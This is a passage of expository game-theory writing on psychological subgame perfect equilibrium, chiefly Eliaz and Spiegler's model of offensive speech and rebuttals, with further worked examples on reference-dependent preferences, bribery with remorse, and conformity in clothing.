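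Payoffs that depend only on initial beliefs cannot capture a player's concern for her own reputation. In a model that the survey describes, someone rolls a die in private and reports a number from 0 to 5, with a six counting as 0. She is paid the number she reports, but dislikes being suspected of cheating. The audience's suspicion before she reports does not depend on the number she then names, so if only that suspicion mattered, she would always report 5. Suppose instead that she cares about the audience's suspicion after her report. If everyone always reported 5, the audience would think that a person who did so had overstated the roll by 2.5 on average, while nobody could suspect a person who reported 0 of overstating it. If each unit of suspected cheating lowers her payoff by more than 2, she would rather report 0 than 5, so always reporting 5 is not an equilibrium.

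Reciprocity and anger also depend on beliefs at the moment of choice. Bob's reciprocity depends on what he thinks Ann intended once he has seen her move. His anger depends on both what he initially expected and what he can still hope to get.

A group's reputation becomes more like an individual's as the group's record gets shorter. If people have seen a camp offend on one of five occasions, an offence on the sixth raises the rate from 20% to 33%, so a speaker can no longer ignore the effect of her own behaviour.

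## When do players follow the same cutoff rule at every stage?

Under a cutoff rule, a player takes an action exactly when some privately known value reaches the cutoff. A strategy is stationary if it prescribes the same behaviour at every stage, whatever has happened before. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that in every PSPE of their model of offensive speech, each state has a single cutoff that applies at all stages. One number per state therefore describes an equilibrium, even though the model has no last stage and a strategy could set a different cutoff after each of infinitely many histories.

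The proof requires a speaker's enjoyment to enter her payoff separately from the loss she suffers if condemned. Each speaker's enjoyment must also be a fresh, independent draw. Her chance of answering criticism from the other side must be the same at every stage, and this holds because that chance depends only on ex-ante probabilities.

Eliaz and Spiegler reissued the paper in April 2026, a month after the version with these proofs. The main results in the new abstract are the same. Spiegler lists the paper online as a working paper.

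### Two camps and a chain of speakers

Each camp is so large that no single member affects its averages. The full model has several levels of sensitivity, but one level is enough to show how the cutoffs work. There are then two states, one in which camp A can offend camp B and one in which B can offend A. In A's state, the game goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a member of A. She privately learns *v*, the satisfaction she would get from offending B, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *g*. She either offends or refrains, and if she refrains the game is over.
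2. If she offends, chance picks another speaker, who comes from either camp with probability 1/2. A speaker from A learns a value of his own. He can support what has happened, perhaps just by keeping silent, or condemn it.
3. If he supports it, chance picks another speaker with the same choice. The game ends with the first condemnation.

For example, a politician mocks an opponent's spouse in an interview. A colleague who is asked about it changes the subject, and somebody then criticises the colleague for not speaking up. Because the model treats offending and supporting alike, I call both "acting" and the alternative "refraining".

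Members of B make no strategic decisions in A's state. When chance picks one of them, he condemns the previous speaker with probability λb. The parameter *b* measures how offensive the act can be to B, and λ measures how readily B's members criticize when offended. By assumption, *g* and *b* lie between 1 and 2, and λ lies between 0 and 1/2.

A speaker from A who refrains gets 0. If she acts, she gets *v*, minus 1 if the next speaker condemns her and she has no effective answer. She can answer only a critic from B, by pointing to an offence that B's own camp did not condemn. She looks for such an offence by recalling a random play of the game in B's state. The rebuttal works if the first speaker in that play offended A and no later speaker from B condemned it, so the condemnation that ended the play came from A.

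Since *g* is above 1, some members of A have values above 1 and would act even if they were sure they would be condemned. Eliaz and Spiegler call these people "fanatics".

### Why speakers use a cutoff

Let β be the probability that the next speaker would condemn her if he came from A, and let μ be the probability that a rebuttal would fail. Each camp supplies the next speaker half the time, so her expected payoff from acting is

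v − β/2 − λbμ/2.

Neither β nor μ depends on *v*. The next speaker sees that she acted but not how much she enjoyed it, and his own value has nothing to do with hers. The chance that a rebuttal fails depends on how B behaves in another state, which the definition of PSPE holds fixed while she compares her options. Everyone who might be in her position therefore faces the same expected cost. Since refraining is worth 0, she acts exactly when *v* is at least as large as that cost. (The model assumes that people who are indifferent act.)

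The cutoff therefore equals the expected cost of acting. This doesn't depend on values being uniformly distributed. The uniform distribution only makes it easy to convert a cutoff into a probability. For example, if the next speaker from A has a cutoff of 0.55 and *g* is 1.1, he refrains half the time.

### Without rebuttals, the cutoff cannot drift

In the benchmark that Eliaz and Spiegler solve first, there are no rebuttals, so μ is 1 and the game is an ordinary one. Write v(k) for the cutoff at stage *k*. The next speaker from A refrains with probability v(k+1)/g, so

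v(k) = λb/2 + v(k+1)/(2g).

The first term is the risk of condemnation from B, and the second is the risk from her own camp. If later speakers are more reluctant to act, acting now is riskier, so the current cutoff is also higher.

A constant cutoff satisfies the equation if

v* = λbg/(2g − 1).

To see whether the cutoff could instead vary from stage to stage, we can rewrite the equation in terms of the distance from v*:

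v(k+1) − v* = 2g · (v(k) − v*).

Since *g* is above 1, this distance more than doubles at every stage. But a cutoff must stay between 0 and *g*, because v(k+1)/*g* is a probability. Any initial difference from v* would eventually take the cutoff outside that range.

Suppose λ = 0.4, b = 1.6 and g = 1.1. Then λb is 0.64 and v* is about 0.587. The table shows the later cutoffs that would make three different first cutoffs optimal:

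| Stage | Starting at 0.570 | Starting at v* | Starting at 0.600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.570 | 0.587 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.587 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.506 | 0.587 | 0.651 |
| 4 | 0.409 | 0.587 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.196 | 0.587 | 0.899 |
| 6 | −0.272 | 0.587 | 1.274 |

A first cutoff of 0.6 makes sense only if speakers at stage 2 are slightly more reluctant than those at stage 1, which requires those at stage 3 to be more reluctant still. By stage 6, speakers would have to refrain with a probability of 1.274/1.1, or about 116%. A first cutoff of 0.57 leads to a negative probability instead.

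So far we have assumed that the cutoff depends only on the stage. A speaker also knows which camps the earlier speakers came from, and her cutoff might depend on that. She learns nothing from their actions, because they must all have acted for the game to reach her. The same argument rules out a cutoff that depends on the earlier speakers' camps. If the cutoff differed from v* after some history, the difference would grow by a factor of 2g with each additional speaker from A, until the cutoff became impossible.

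The cutoff is the same at every stage only because the game has no last stage. If it had one, the last speaker could act without any risk of condemnation, so her cutoff would be 0. With the same numbers, the speakers before her would have cutoffs of 0.32, 0.465, 0.532 and so on, working backward, and these approach 0.587. A long finite game would therefore have nearly constant cutoffs until close to the end. In the infinite game every speaker has the same prospects, so the cutoff is exactly 0.587 throughout.

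The share of A's members who refrain is v*/g = λb/(2g − 1), or 0.533 in the example. It rises if B condemns more often and falls if A's members enjoy offending more. It is never zero, because half of all later speakers come from B and some of them condemn, so a member of A who gains almost nothing from offending would rather refrain. Members who refrain in turn create a risk for other members of A. Of the total expected loss of 0.587, 0.32 comes from the risk from B and 0.267 from the risk from A.

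### Adding the rebuttal

With rebuttals, μ depends on the strategies we are trying to find, so we can't calculate it yet, but it is the same at every stage of A's state. A rebuttal draws on complete plays of B's state, starting from the first speaker. Nothing that happens in A's state changes how likely those plays are, so a speaker at stage 20 is as likely to find an example as a speaker at stage 1.

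We can therefore treat μ as an unknown constant:

v(k) = λbμ/2 + v(k+1)/(2g).

This is the benchmark equation with a smaller first term. The constant solution is now λbgμ/(2g − 1). Any other solution's distance from it still grows by a factor of 2g at each stage, so only the constant solution stays between 0 and g. If rebuttals never fail, μ is 0, the cutoff is 0 and everybody acts.

To show that behaviour is stationary, we used only the fact that μ is constant, not its value. We can therefore use stationarity to calculate μ without circular reasoning.

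Let *x* be the share of B's members who refrain in B's state. For A's rebuttal to work, the first speaker in the recalled play must have offended A, which has probability 1 − x. The condemnation that ended the play must also have come from A. At each later stage, a speaker from A condemns with probability λb/2 and a speaker from B with probability x/2, so the first condemnation comes from A with probability λb/(λb + x). The probability that the rebuttal fails is therefore

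μ = 1 − (1 − x) · λb/(λb + x) = (1 + λb)x/(λb + x).

This last expression, denoted φ(*x*), rises from 0 to 1 as *x* does, most steeply at the beginning. If 10% of B's members refrain and λb is 0.64, rebuttals fail 22% of the time. In 10% of plays the first speaker refrains, so there is no offence to point to, and in another 12% a member of B condemns the offence later. φ is not a straight line because a play that continues for several stages gives B's members several chances to object. In the benchmark, by contrast, the payoff loss from acting rises in proportion to the share who condemn.

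Write *c* for the benchmark share λb/(2g − 1). If *x* is the share who refrain in B, the share who refrain in A is

y = cφ(x).

The states mirror each other, so it is also true that x = cφ(y). The two shares have to be equal. If *x* were larger than *y*, φ(x) would be larger than φ(y), and the two equations would then make *y* larger than *x*. An equilibrium therefore satisfies the single equation

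x = cφ(x).

One solution is x = 0. For a positive solution, we can divide both sides by *x* and rearrange:

x = c · (λb − 2g + 2).

The number in brackets is below 1, so fewer people refrain than in the benchmark. If it is zero or negative, there is no positive solution and everybody acts. Some people refrain only if *g* is below 1 + λb/2.

### What rebuttals do to the numbers

The table keeps λ at 0.4 and *b* at 1.6. Each row starts with a share of B who refrain and gives the share of A who would then refrain, for two values of *g*:

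| Share of B who refrain | Chance that A's rebuttal fails | Share of A who refrain if g = 1.1 | Share of A who refrain if g = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.222 | 0.118 | 0.079 |
| 0.235 | 0.440 | 0.235 | 0.156 |
| 0.4 | 0.631 | 0.336 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.533 | 0.356 |

In the last row, nobody in B offends, so A's members have no offense to cite and behave as in the benchmark. This cannot be an equilibrium, because B's members have the same preferences as A's and some of them would offend.

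With *g* at 1.1, the shares match at 0.235, so rebuttals reduce the share who refrain from 0.533 to 0.235. The cutoff falls from 0.587 to 0.258, of which 0.141 comes from the risk of condemnation by B and 0.117 from the same risk in A. Each part is 44% of its former size. A rebuttal doesn't protect against critics in one's own camp, but there are fewer of them because some members of A who would have condemned an offence now support it.

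With *g* at 1.4, the benchmark share is 0.356, and with rebuttals it falls to 0. No positive share is possible because, if a share *x* refrained, a person exactly at the cutoff would have a value of 1.4x but a lower expected cost. Her own camp would contribute 0.5x to that cost, and B would contribute 0.32φ(x), which is less than 0.82x for any positive *x*. Her total cost would therefore be less than 1.32x, so she would rather act, and the cutoff would have to be lower, however small *x* is. With *g* at 1.1, the person at the cutoff has a value of only 1.1x, so her cost can equal it.

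The shares also match at 0 when *g* is 1.1, and only a further argument, about stability, can choose between the two equilibria.

Eliaz and Spiegler interpret the condition for a positive share to mean that the probability of condemnation from the other camp must be more than twice the fraction of fanatics, which they take to be *g* − 1. Strictly, the fraction is (*g* − 1)/*g*, which is about 9% when *g* is 1.1 and 29% when *g* is 1.4.

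The value of 0.64 for λb is within the model's stated limits but conflicts with an explanation that Eliaz and Spiegler offer for the probability of condemnation. In that explanation, each member of B has a level of distress drawn at random between 0 and *b*, and a cost of speaking out drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. He condemns the offence if his distress exceeds his cost. The maximum cost is larger than *b*, so the probability that he condemns it is below 0.5. If λ is 0.3 and *b* is 1.5, λb is 0.45, which is consistent with the explanation. With these values, rebuttals reduce the share who refrain from 0.375 to 0.094 when *g* is 1.1, and from 0.25 to 0 when *g* is 1.4. This is the same pattern as when λb is 0.64, though civility is weaker from the start.

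### When the rule changes or disappears

Suppose that people who enjoy offending others are also more sensitive to condemnation, so that it reduces the payoff of someone who values offending at v by 2v² instead of 1. If the chance of condemnation without an effective answer is 0.6, acting is worth v − 1.2v². This is positive only for values below about 0.83, so the people who would enjoy acting most refrain. The model avoids this by subtracting the same amount from everyone's value. A cutoff rule would still hold under some weaker assumptions, as long as acting becomes worthwhile at some value and stays worthwhile at all higher ones.

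Because the draws are independent, a speaker learns nothing useful from the past. If all members of a camp shared an unobserved mood, speakers would infer from a long run of support that the camp was probably in an offensive mood and that the next member was unlikely to object. Later speakers would have reason to act at lower values than earlier ones. A speaker would also learn something about the mood from her own value, so the expected cost would no longer be the same for everyone in her position.

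In *Informative Imitation* (2026), the past does carry information. People decide in turn whether to take a risky action, and whether it pays depends on a hidden state. Each person sees how many of a fixed number of recent predecessors took the action, and some people also see the state. Those who don't see the state, and whose costs are neither very high nor very low, use a cutoff in the number of predecessors who took the action, so a person with the same cost may act after one history and not after another.

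Independent draws don't guarantee the same cutoff at every stage if their range changes. In the benchmark, suppose that *g* is 1.1 at odd stages and 1.4 at even ones, with λb still at 0.64. The cutoff is then 0.518 at odd stages and 0.556 at even ones. It is lower at odd stages because the next speaker from the same camp is likely to be keener and therefore less likely to condemn.

The chance that a rebuttal fails must also be the same at every stage. A rebuttal may be less convincing from someone who joins in after others than from the person who started. With *g* at 1.1, if a rebuttal fails with probability 0.44 for the first speaker and always fails for later ones, the first cutoff is 0.407 and all later ones are 0.587. Speakers still use cutoffs, and the equation still determines them uniquely, but the strategy is no longer stationary. If μ depended on the camps of earlier speakers, the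 cutoff would too. Using ex-ante probabilities from a different state excludes all such effects.

Eliaz and Spiegler write that their results would carry over to other distributions, although without simple expressions for the cutoffs. The stationarity result carries over if values are spread out enough. A small change in the next cutoff changes the present one by that amount times half the density of values at that point, a factor of 1/(2g) for a uniform distribution. If the density is below 2 everywhere, this factor is below 1, so differences between cutoffs still grow from one stage to the next and the proof still works.

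The cutoff can change from stage to stage if many people have nearly the same value. In the benchmark with λb at 0.64, suppose that 90% of A's members have values spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6, while the other 10% are fanatics. There are then three constant cutoffs, 0.32, 0.551 and 0.77, at which the shares who refrain are 0, 46% and 90%. In other equilibria the cutoff changes over time, for example from 0.54 to 0.549 and then gradually towards 0.551. These cutoffs stay within the permitted range because a small change in the cutoff moves so many people across it that the differences shrink from stage to stage. This happens without any rebuttals, in an ordinary game where each speaker's choice depends on how many others she expects to join in.

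## Why are there several equilibria, and which one is selected?

In the offensive speech model with one level of sensitivity, the share *x* of each camp who refrain must satisfy x = cφ(x). Here *c* is the share who would refrain if rebuttals did not exist, and φ(x) is the chance that a rebuttal fails when a share *x* of the rival camp refrain. With λb at 0.64 and *g* at 1.1, both 0 and 0.235 solve the equation, so the same people, with the same preferences, could all be offensive, or nearly a quarter of them could refrain.

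### Where the second solution comes from

Without rebuttals there is only one solution. If people expect a share *x* of their own camp to refrain, acting has an expected cost of λb/2 + x/2, and the share whose values lie below that cost is (λb + x)/(2g). This share is a straight line in *x* that starts above zero and has a slope below 1, so it equals *x* exactly once.

With rebuttals, 0 is always a solution, because a rebuttal never fails when nobody in the rival camp refrains. Whether there is a second solution depends on the shape of φ. A simpler rebuttal that worked whenever a randomly recalled member of the rival camp was offensive, whatever that person's colleagues did next, would fail with probability *x*. The equation would then be x = cx, which only 0 solves because *c* is below 1.

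In the actual model, a rebuttal also fails if someone in the offender's camp objected later, so φ(x) = (1 + λb)x/(λb + x) rises steeply at first. If 1% of the rival camp refrain, rebuttals fail 2.5% of the time, which leads 1.35% of this camp to refrain. But φ flattens as *x* grows, and if the whole rival camp refrained, only 53% of this camp would. The curve cφ(x) is therefore above *x* when *x* is small and positive, and below it at x = 1. The two cross once between these points, at x = cθ, where θ = λb − 2g + 2.

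The slope of the curve at zero is (1 + λb)/(2g − 1), and θ is the numerator minus the denominator. If θ is positive, the slope is above 1 and there is a second solution. When *g* is 1.4, the slope is 0.91, so the curve stays below *x* and 0 is the only solution. At the positive solution, θ also equals the probability that a rebuttal fails, which is 44% when *g* is 1.1.

Psychological games can have several equilibria without this kind of curve. In the trust game with guilt, Bob's payoff from grabbing is linear in α, but his best action jumps from grabbing to sharing when α passes 2/5. In the speech model, people's values are spread evenly, so the population's response has no such jump.

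### Several levels of sensitivity

The full model ranks occasions by how sensitive they are. Eliaz and Spiegler give the example of insulting a soldier on Memorial Day rather than on an ordinary day. On more sensitive occasions, speakers enjoy offending less (*g* is lower) and their targets mind more (*b* is higher), so θ is higher too.

Every PSPE has a threshold level. Below it, nobody refrains. At the threshold and above, the share who refrain is cθ, calculated from that level's own *b* and *g*. The threshold can be any level where θ is positive, or it can lie above the top level, in which case nobody refrains anywhere. There is one equilibrium for each of these thresholds and no others. With three levels and λ at 0.4, for example:

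| Level | *b* | *g* | θ | Share who refrain, threshold at medium | Threshold at high | Threshold above high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 8.6% | 0 | 0 |
| High | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 23.5% | 23.5% | 0 |

Eliaz and Spiegler start the proof at the most sensitive level, where speakers can cite only the mirror state, the equally sensitive state in which the other camp can offend. This level therefore works like the one-level model, and its share is either 0 or 23.5%.

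If it is 0, rebuttals that cite the high level never fail. Speakers at the medium and low levels can also cite the high level, so they have nothing to fear from the rival camp and nobody refrains at any level. A breakdown at one level always spreads to less sensitive levels, but not necessarily to more sensitive ones, because someone who offends on a solemn occasion can't defend himself by citing an insult on an ordinary day.

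If 23.5% refrain at the high level, a rebuttal that cites that level fails 44% of the time. If speakers at the medium level used this rebuttal, 18.9% of them would refrain. A rebuttal citing the medium level would then fail only 38% of the time, so these speakers would rather cite their own level. Once they do, the share who refrain at the medium level also has only two possible values, 0 and 8.6%. At 8.6%, rebuttals citing that level fail 20% of the time. The same argument applies at each lower level. Speakers therefore always do best by citing the mirror state, though if nobody refrains at several levels, citing another of those levels works equally well.

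### What happens after a small disturbance

Eliaz and Spiegler choose among these equilibria by dynamic stability. If the share who refrain moves slightly away from its equilibrium value, the share who want to refrain may change in response. The equilibrium is stable if, at every level of sensitivity, the response differs from the equilibrium share by less than the original disturbance. With one level, the slope of cφ at the equilibrium must be below 1.

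The slope at any *x* is c(1 + λb)λb/(λb + x)². At zero it equals (1 + λb)/(2g − 1), which is 1.37 in the example with *g* = 1.1. At the positive solution, λb + *x* is 1.37 times as large as at zero, so the slope is 1.37/1.37², or 0.73. In general the two slopes are reciprocals, so when there are two equilibria, only the one in which some people refrain is stable. If θ is negative, 0 is the only equilibrium and it is stable.

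If a disturbance leads 1% of people to refrain instead of nobody, repeating the calculation gives shares of 1.35%, 1.80% and 2.39% in the next three rounds. The share reaches 11.8% after ten rounds and 22.5% after twenty. If it starts at 40%, it falls to 33.6%, 30.1% and 28.0% as it approaches 23.5%.

With several levels, the only stable equilibrium has the lowest possible threshold, which is the medium level in the table. That is also the equilibrium with the least offensive speech. (The definition in the March 2026 version of the paper puts *c* inside φ, using φ(cx) instead of cφ(x). Taken literally, it would sometimes leave no stable equilibrium, for example when λb is 0.64 and *g* is 1.3. The explanation and the proof use cφ(x).)

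Their test treats each level separately, but the order of recovery matters. Suppose norms have broken down at every level and a few people begin to refrain only at the medium level. Other speakers can still cite the high level, where rebuttals never fail, so their restraint dies out. Restraint has to return at the high level first. This order doesn't affect which equilibrium is stable, because a small change at the high level is enough to upset the complete breakdown.

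### Stronger feelings and more rebuttals

In the stable equilibrium, fewer people refrain when *g* is higher, and more refrain when *b* or λ is higher. All this is also true without rebuttals. The table compares the two versions of the model, starting from *b* at 1.6 and *g* at 1.1:

| Change | Share who refrain without rebuttals | Share who refrain with rebuttals | Plays that end in a successful rebuttal |
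|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 23.5% | 31% |
| *g* rises by 10% | 45.1% | 9.9% | 61% |
| *b* rises by 10% | 58.7% | 29.6% | 25% |
| Both rise by 10% | 49.6% | 14.1% | 51% |

Rebuttals strengthen the response to *g*, which Eliaz and Spiegler call a multiplier effect. When people enjoy offending more, a speaker has less to fear from her own camp. The rival camp also becomes more offensive and objects less, which gives her more examples to cite in a rebuttal. As long as some people still refrain, the share who refrain falls by exactly 1 + λb times as many percentage points as it would without rebuttals.

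Raising *b* sometimes has a smaller effect in percentage points with rebuttals than without. With *g* at 1.2, raising *b* from 1.6 to 1.76 adds 4.3 percentage points with rebuttals and 4.6 without. The proportional change is still larger with rebuttals because the starting share is much smaller.

The last column is the probability of a successful rebuttal, (1 − θ)². First, a member of A must offend and the play must end with condemnation from B, which happens with probability 1 − θ. The speaker must then recall a play in the mirror state where the same thing happened with the camps reversed, which also has probability 1 − θ. When θ is 0.44, the product is 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.31. If θ is zero or negative, every play begins with an offence and ends with a successful rebuttal.

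To represent polarization, Eliaz and Spiegler multiply *b* and *g* by the same number, so that people enjoy offending others more and their targets are more easily offended. They show that a small increase from the starting point makes both offensive speech and rebuttals more frequent. In the last row of the table, polarization reduces restraint even without rebuttals, though only from 53.3% to 49.6%.

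Rebuttals can turn such a modest decline into a fall to zero. At the medium level in the earlier example, raising *b* and *g* by about 11% brings θ to zero, so the share who refrain falls from 8.6% to 0%. Without rebuttals, it would fall from 43% to 40%.

This result depends on the assumption that polarization makes people enjoy offending more but does not make them mind condemnation more. Condemnation still lowers their payoff by 1, so it deters them less. If they also minded condemnation 10% more, the two changes would offset each other and only the increase in *b* would matter. The share who refrain would then rise to 29.6%, as in the third row. To apply the model to a polarized society, we would need to know whether its members have become less sensitive to condemnation relative to how much they enjoy offending.

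### How much the stability argument assumes

In a PSPE, everyone's expectations are correct. After a disturbance some are wrong, and the definition of PSPE doesn't specify how people then behave. Analysing dynamic stability therefore requires an additional assumption about how behaviour adjusts.

The selection of the civil equilibrium depends little on how people adjust. Eliaz and Spiegler describe cφ(x) as an individual's response to the population, but the factor *c* already includes the adjustment of the rest of her camp. If she instead took the current behaviour of both camps as given, her response would be (λbφ(x) + x)/(2g). Its slope is 1.2 at zero and 0.85 at the positive solution, so the same equilibrium is stable, although behaviour returns to it more slowly. The same equilibrium is also selected if only some people adjust in each round.

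A society could remain close to a complete breakdown for a long time even though the breakdown is unstable. With *g* at 1.3, the slope at zero is 1.025, so a very small share who refrain would take about 28 rounds to double. If every member always followed the equilibrium, no disturbance would start a recovery.

It is also unclear how players would learn what they need to know. Battigalli and Dufwenberg note that repeated play may teach players what others do, but this may not be enough in a psychological game, where payoffs also depend on beliefs. This is less of a problem in Eliaz and Spiegler's model, because the success of a rebuttal depends on how people behaved in other plays, which is publicly visible. In the trust game, Bob would have to learn what Ann expected, which he can't observe directly.

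Often more than one equilibrium is stable. In the bravery game, timidity and boldness are both stable, but the even mix is unstable because any small change in the friends' expectation makes the player strictly prefer one act. The trust game with guilt also has one stable equilibrium with trust and one without. Moving from one stable equilibrium to the other requires expectations to cross a threshold, which is 1/2 in the bravery game and 2/5 in the trust game. The speech model has no such threshold, because any positive share who refrain is enough to start a recovery.

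This depends on how people's values are distributed. In the earlier example where 90% of values lie between 0.5 and 0.6, even the model without rebuttals has two stable equilibria.

When people care about reciprocity, several equilibria can all be stable. In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg discuss an example by Matthew Rabin in which two people choose between opera and boxing. Both want to go to the same event, but one prefers opera and the other boxing. If they cared only about their own payoffs, there would be two equilibria without randomisation, one with both at the opera and one with both at the boxing. With strong enough reciprocity, there is also a third, in which each goes alone to his or her favourite event. Each thinks the other is being unkind, so each gives up the 1/2 he or she could gain by joining the other, because joining would raise the other's payoff from 0 to 1.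 In all three equilibria, both people strictly prefer what they are doing, so a small change in expectations would not change their choices.

### Choosing the equilibrium one likes best

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, suggest that when a person's payoff depends on her own earlier expectations and there are several equilibria, she might pick the one she likes best. They reason that she will do this if she is free to make any plan she will actually follow. They call this choice a preferred personal equilibrium.

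Their example is a shopper who values a pair of shoes at 1 and compares what she gets and pays with what she expected. Suppose the price is 1.2 and losses count three times as much as gains:

| What she expected | Payoff from buying | Payoff from not buying |
|---|---|---|
| To buy | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Not to buy | −2.8 | 0 |

She will follow either plan if she expects to. There is also an equilibrium in which she expects to buy with probability 0.64, but Kőszegi and Rabin consider it unstable. Of the two stable plans, she chooses not buying because she prefers 0 to −0.2.

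In *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, Kőszegi (2010) doubts that people can always make this selection. Someone who is pessimistic about life may lack the energy to study or exercise, and so fulfil her low expectations. She would be better off in the optimistic equilibrium, but she may not be able to simply decide to be optimistic. Changing her expectations may also be unpleasant in itself.

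Another example from the paper suggests a different way to narrow down the equilibria. An athlete recovering from knee surgery gets 16 if she expects to train and does, and 4 if she expects not to train and doesn't. She would carry out either plan. This changes if she can also hire a motivating trainer. If she expected not to train, hiring the trainer would give her 5 instead of 4, so she would no longer follow that plan. If she expected to hire the trainer, she would get 12 from doing so but 13 from training alone, so she wouldn't follow that plan either. The only definite plan she would carry out is to train alone, which gives her 16. Like the small project in the larger trust game, the option to hire a trainer affects the result even though it isn't used.

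Selecting the equilibrium a player prefers is harder to justify when the relevant expectations belong to other people. The player in the bravery game would choose the timid equilibrium, but he can't choose what his friends expect, and they are better off in the bold one. Rabin's couple would also disagree about which equilibrium to select, since one prefers opera and the other boxing.

In the speech model, choosing by speakers' payoffs would reverse the selection. If everybody is offensive, no speaker suffers condemnation, and with *g* at 1.1 a speaker gets 0.55 on average, compared with 0.32 in the stable equilibrium. Every speaker with a positive value *v* does better after a breakdown of norms. This comparison leaves out the people they offend. Eliaz and Spiegler decline to add the two groups' utilities, because they think it inappropriate to favour people who enjoy offending others or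 who take offence quickly.

### What earlier moves reveal

Forward induction uses a player's move as evidence of what she expected. In the trust game with strong guilt, it selects the equilibrium with trust. Ann and Bob both get their highest equilibrium payoffs in this equilibrium, but the argument doesn't require them to agree on the best equilibrium.

Dufwenberg (1996) applies the same reasoning to marriage. Guilt about leaving a spouse makes several equilibria possible, in which the couple doesn't marry, marries and later divorces, or stays married for life. For some parameter values, agreeing to marry shows so much trust that the other spouse would feel too guilty to divorce, so only the equilibrium with a lasting marriage remains.

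This kind of argument works only if there is an earlier move that makes sense under some of the possible expectations but not others. The bravery game has no earlier move. In the speech model with *g* at 1.1, anyone with a value above 0.258 would offend in either equilibrium, so a later speaker who sees an offence can't tell which equilibrium the offender expected. Refraining would be more informative, because after a complete breakdown nobody has a reason to refrain. But refraining ends the game, so no later speaker can respond to it.

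## How is the concept used in other applied models?

To build a model around PSPE, an economist needs a set of moves, the material payoffs and a motive that depends on expectations. The work then goes roughly as follows:

1. Name the motive and check that it really depends on beliefs.
2. Decide whose belief enters the payoff, and when that person holds it.
3. Find the profiles that are SPEs of their own fixed-belief games.
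4. If there are several, give a reason to expect one of them, or report them all.

Checking the motive first can make the other steps unnecessary. Attanasi and Nagel (2008), in *A Survey of Psychological Games*, consider a trust game in which the second mover, Bob, dislikes having more money than the first mover, Ann. If Bob grabs, he has 4 and Ann has nothing, so his payoff is 4 − 4*d*, where *d* measures his dislike of being ahead. When *d* is above 1/2, he shares regardless of what Ann expected. His payoff doesn't depend on beliefs, so an ordinary SPE is enough.

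The right equilibrium concept for a model depends on when the beliefs that affect payoffs are held. PSPE fits if only expectations from before play matter, as in Eliaz and Spiegler's model of offensive speech. Many applied models need a related concept. According to Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey, most applied work with psychological games uses theories of reciprocity, on topics from wage setting to climate negotiations. Sequential reciprocity requires beliefs that are updated during play. A smaller group of papers uses guilt to study topics such as tax evasion, embezzlement and expert advice.

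### Bribes and remorse

Huang and Wu (1994), in *More Order Without More Law*, study corruption among a principal, a supervisor who works for the principal, and an agent the supervisor oversees. In their models, people feel more or less remorse about corruption depending on how likely others thought it was. The models have several equilibria, which Huang and Wu interpret as different social norms and organisational cultures, or as their absence.

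Suppose a builder has broken a safety rule and can offer an inspector a bribe of 6 to overlook it. If he offers nothing, he has to make repairs that cost 10. If she accepts the bribe, he avoids the repairs and is 4 better off than if he had offered nothing. If she refuses, he has to make the repairs and also pay a penalty of 2. The inspector works for a city, which believes before play that she would refuse a bribe with probability *h*.

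| What happens | Builder's payoff | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | 0 | 0 |
| Offer, then Accept | 4 | 6 − 10*h* |
| Offer, then Refuse | −2 | 0 |

The inspector accepts if *h* is below 0.6 and refuses if it is above. The game has three PSPEs. If *h* is 0, the builder offers a bribe and she takes it. If *h* is 1, she would refuse, so he offers nothing. If *h* is 0.6, she is indifferent, and he makes the offer because his expected payoff from it is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4.

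In the honest equilibrium, the builder never offers the inspector a bribe. Any *h* of at least 2/3 is possible in a psychological Nash equilibrium, because it is enough to deter the builder and the inspector never has to respond to an offer. Subgame perfection leaves only *h* = 1. At *h* = 0.8, for example, a bribe is worth −2 to her, so she would refuse every time, not just 80% of the time. Remorse here depends only on what the city expected at the outset, so this is a PSPE in the strict sense.

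The city can also impose an expected penalty *f* on an inspector who takes a bribe. If she felt no remorse, the penalty would have to exceed 6 to make her refuse. With remorse, no penalty is needed in an honest city, because a bribe is already worth −4 to her there. In a corrupt city, a penalty of 5 doesn't end corruption, since a bribe is still worth 1 when everybody expects her to take it, but it lowers the value of *h* above which she would refuse from 0.6 to 0.1. A penalty of 7 makes honesty the only equilibrium. If people then come to expect honesty, the city can remove the penalty and honesty remains an equilibrium. This last step goes beyond PSPE, which does not describe how expectations change when the rules do.

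Forward induction selects an equilibrium in Dufwenberg's model of marriage, but it does not do so here. Without guilt, that model predicts no marriages, but when spouses can feel guilt, agreeing to marry reveals the trust that a divorce would betray. The builder's offer shows that he thinks the inspector may well accept, but her remorse depends on what the *city* expected, and his offer is no evidence of that. If the modeller had put the builder's expectation into her payoff instead, she could have inferred from the offer that *h* was at most 2/3, but any lower value would still have been possible.

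Guilt models usually treat every expectation as equally binding. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that this may be unrealistic. If a taxi driver expected a passenger's entire wallet, she might find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. Similarly, an inspector would probably feel bad about disappointing a city that expected her to be honest, but she is less likely to feel bad about disappointing one that expected her to work unpaid at weekends.

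### Norms that depend on what others conclude

Some norms rest on a different concern, that other people will draw conclusions from what someone does. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a special case of a model by Douglas Bernheim, in which people choose how bright their clothes are. Each person has a favourite brightness *t*, spread evenly between 0 and 2, and wears brightness *c*. Onlookers see *c* and form an estimate *t_c* of the wearer's taste. The fashionable taste is 1, and the wearer's payoff is

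−(t − c)² − (1 − t_c)².

Suppose everybody wears 1. Someone whose favourite brightness is 0.2 then loses 0.8² = 0.64 from not wearing it. She loses nothing from her reputation, because onlookers learn nothing about her taste and estimate it at the average of 1. If she wore 0.2 and onlookers took her taste to be an extreme, 0 or 2, she would lose 1. So she conforms, and so does everybody else.

If onlookers were going to learn her taste anyway, she would wear 0.2 and lose 0.64 from her reputation. Her payoff would be the same as when she conforms and hides her taste.

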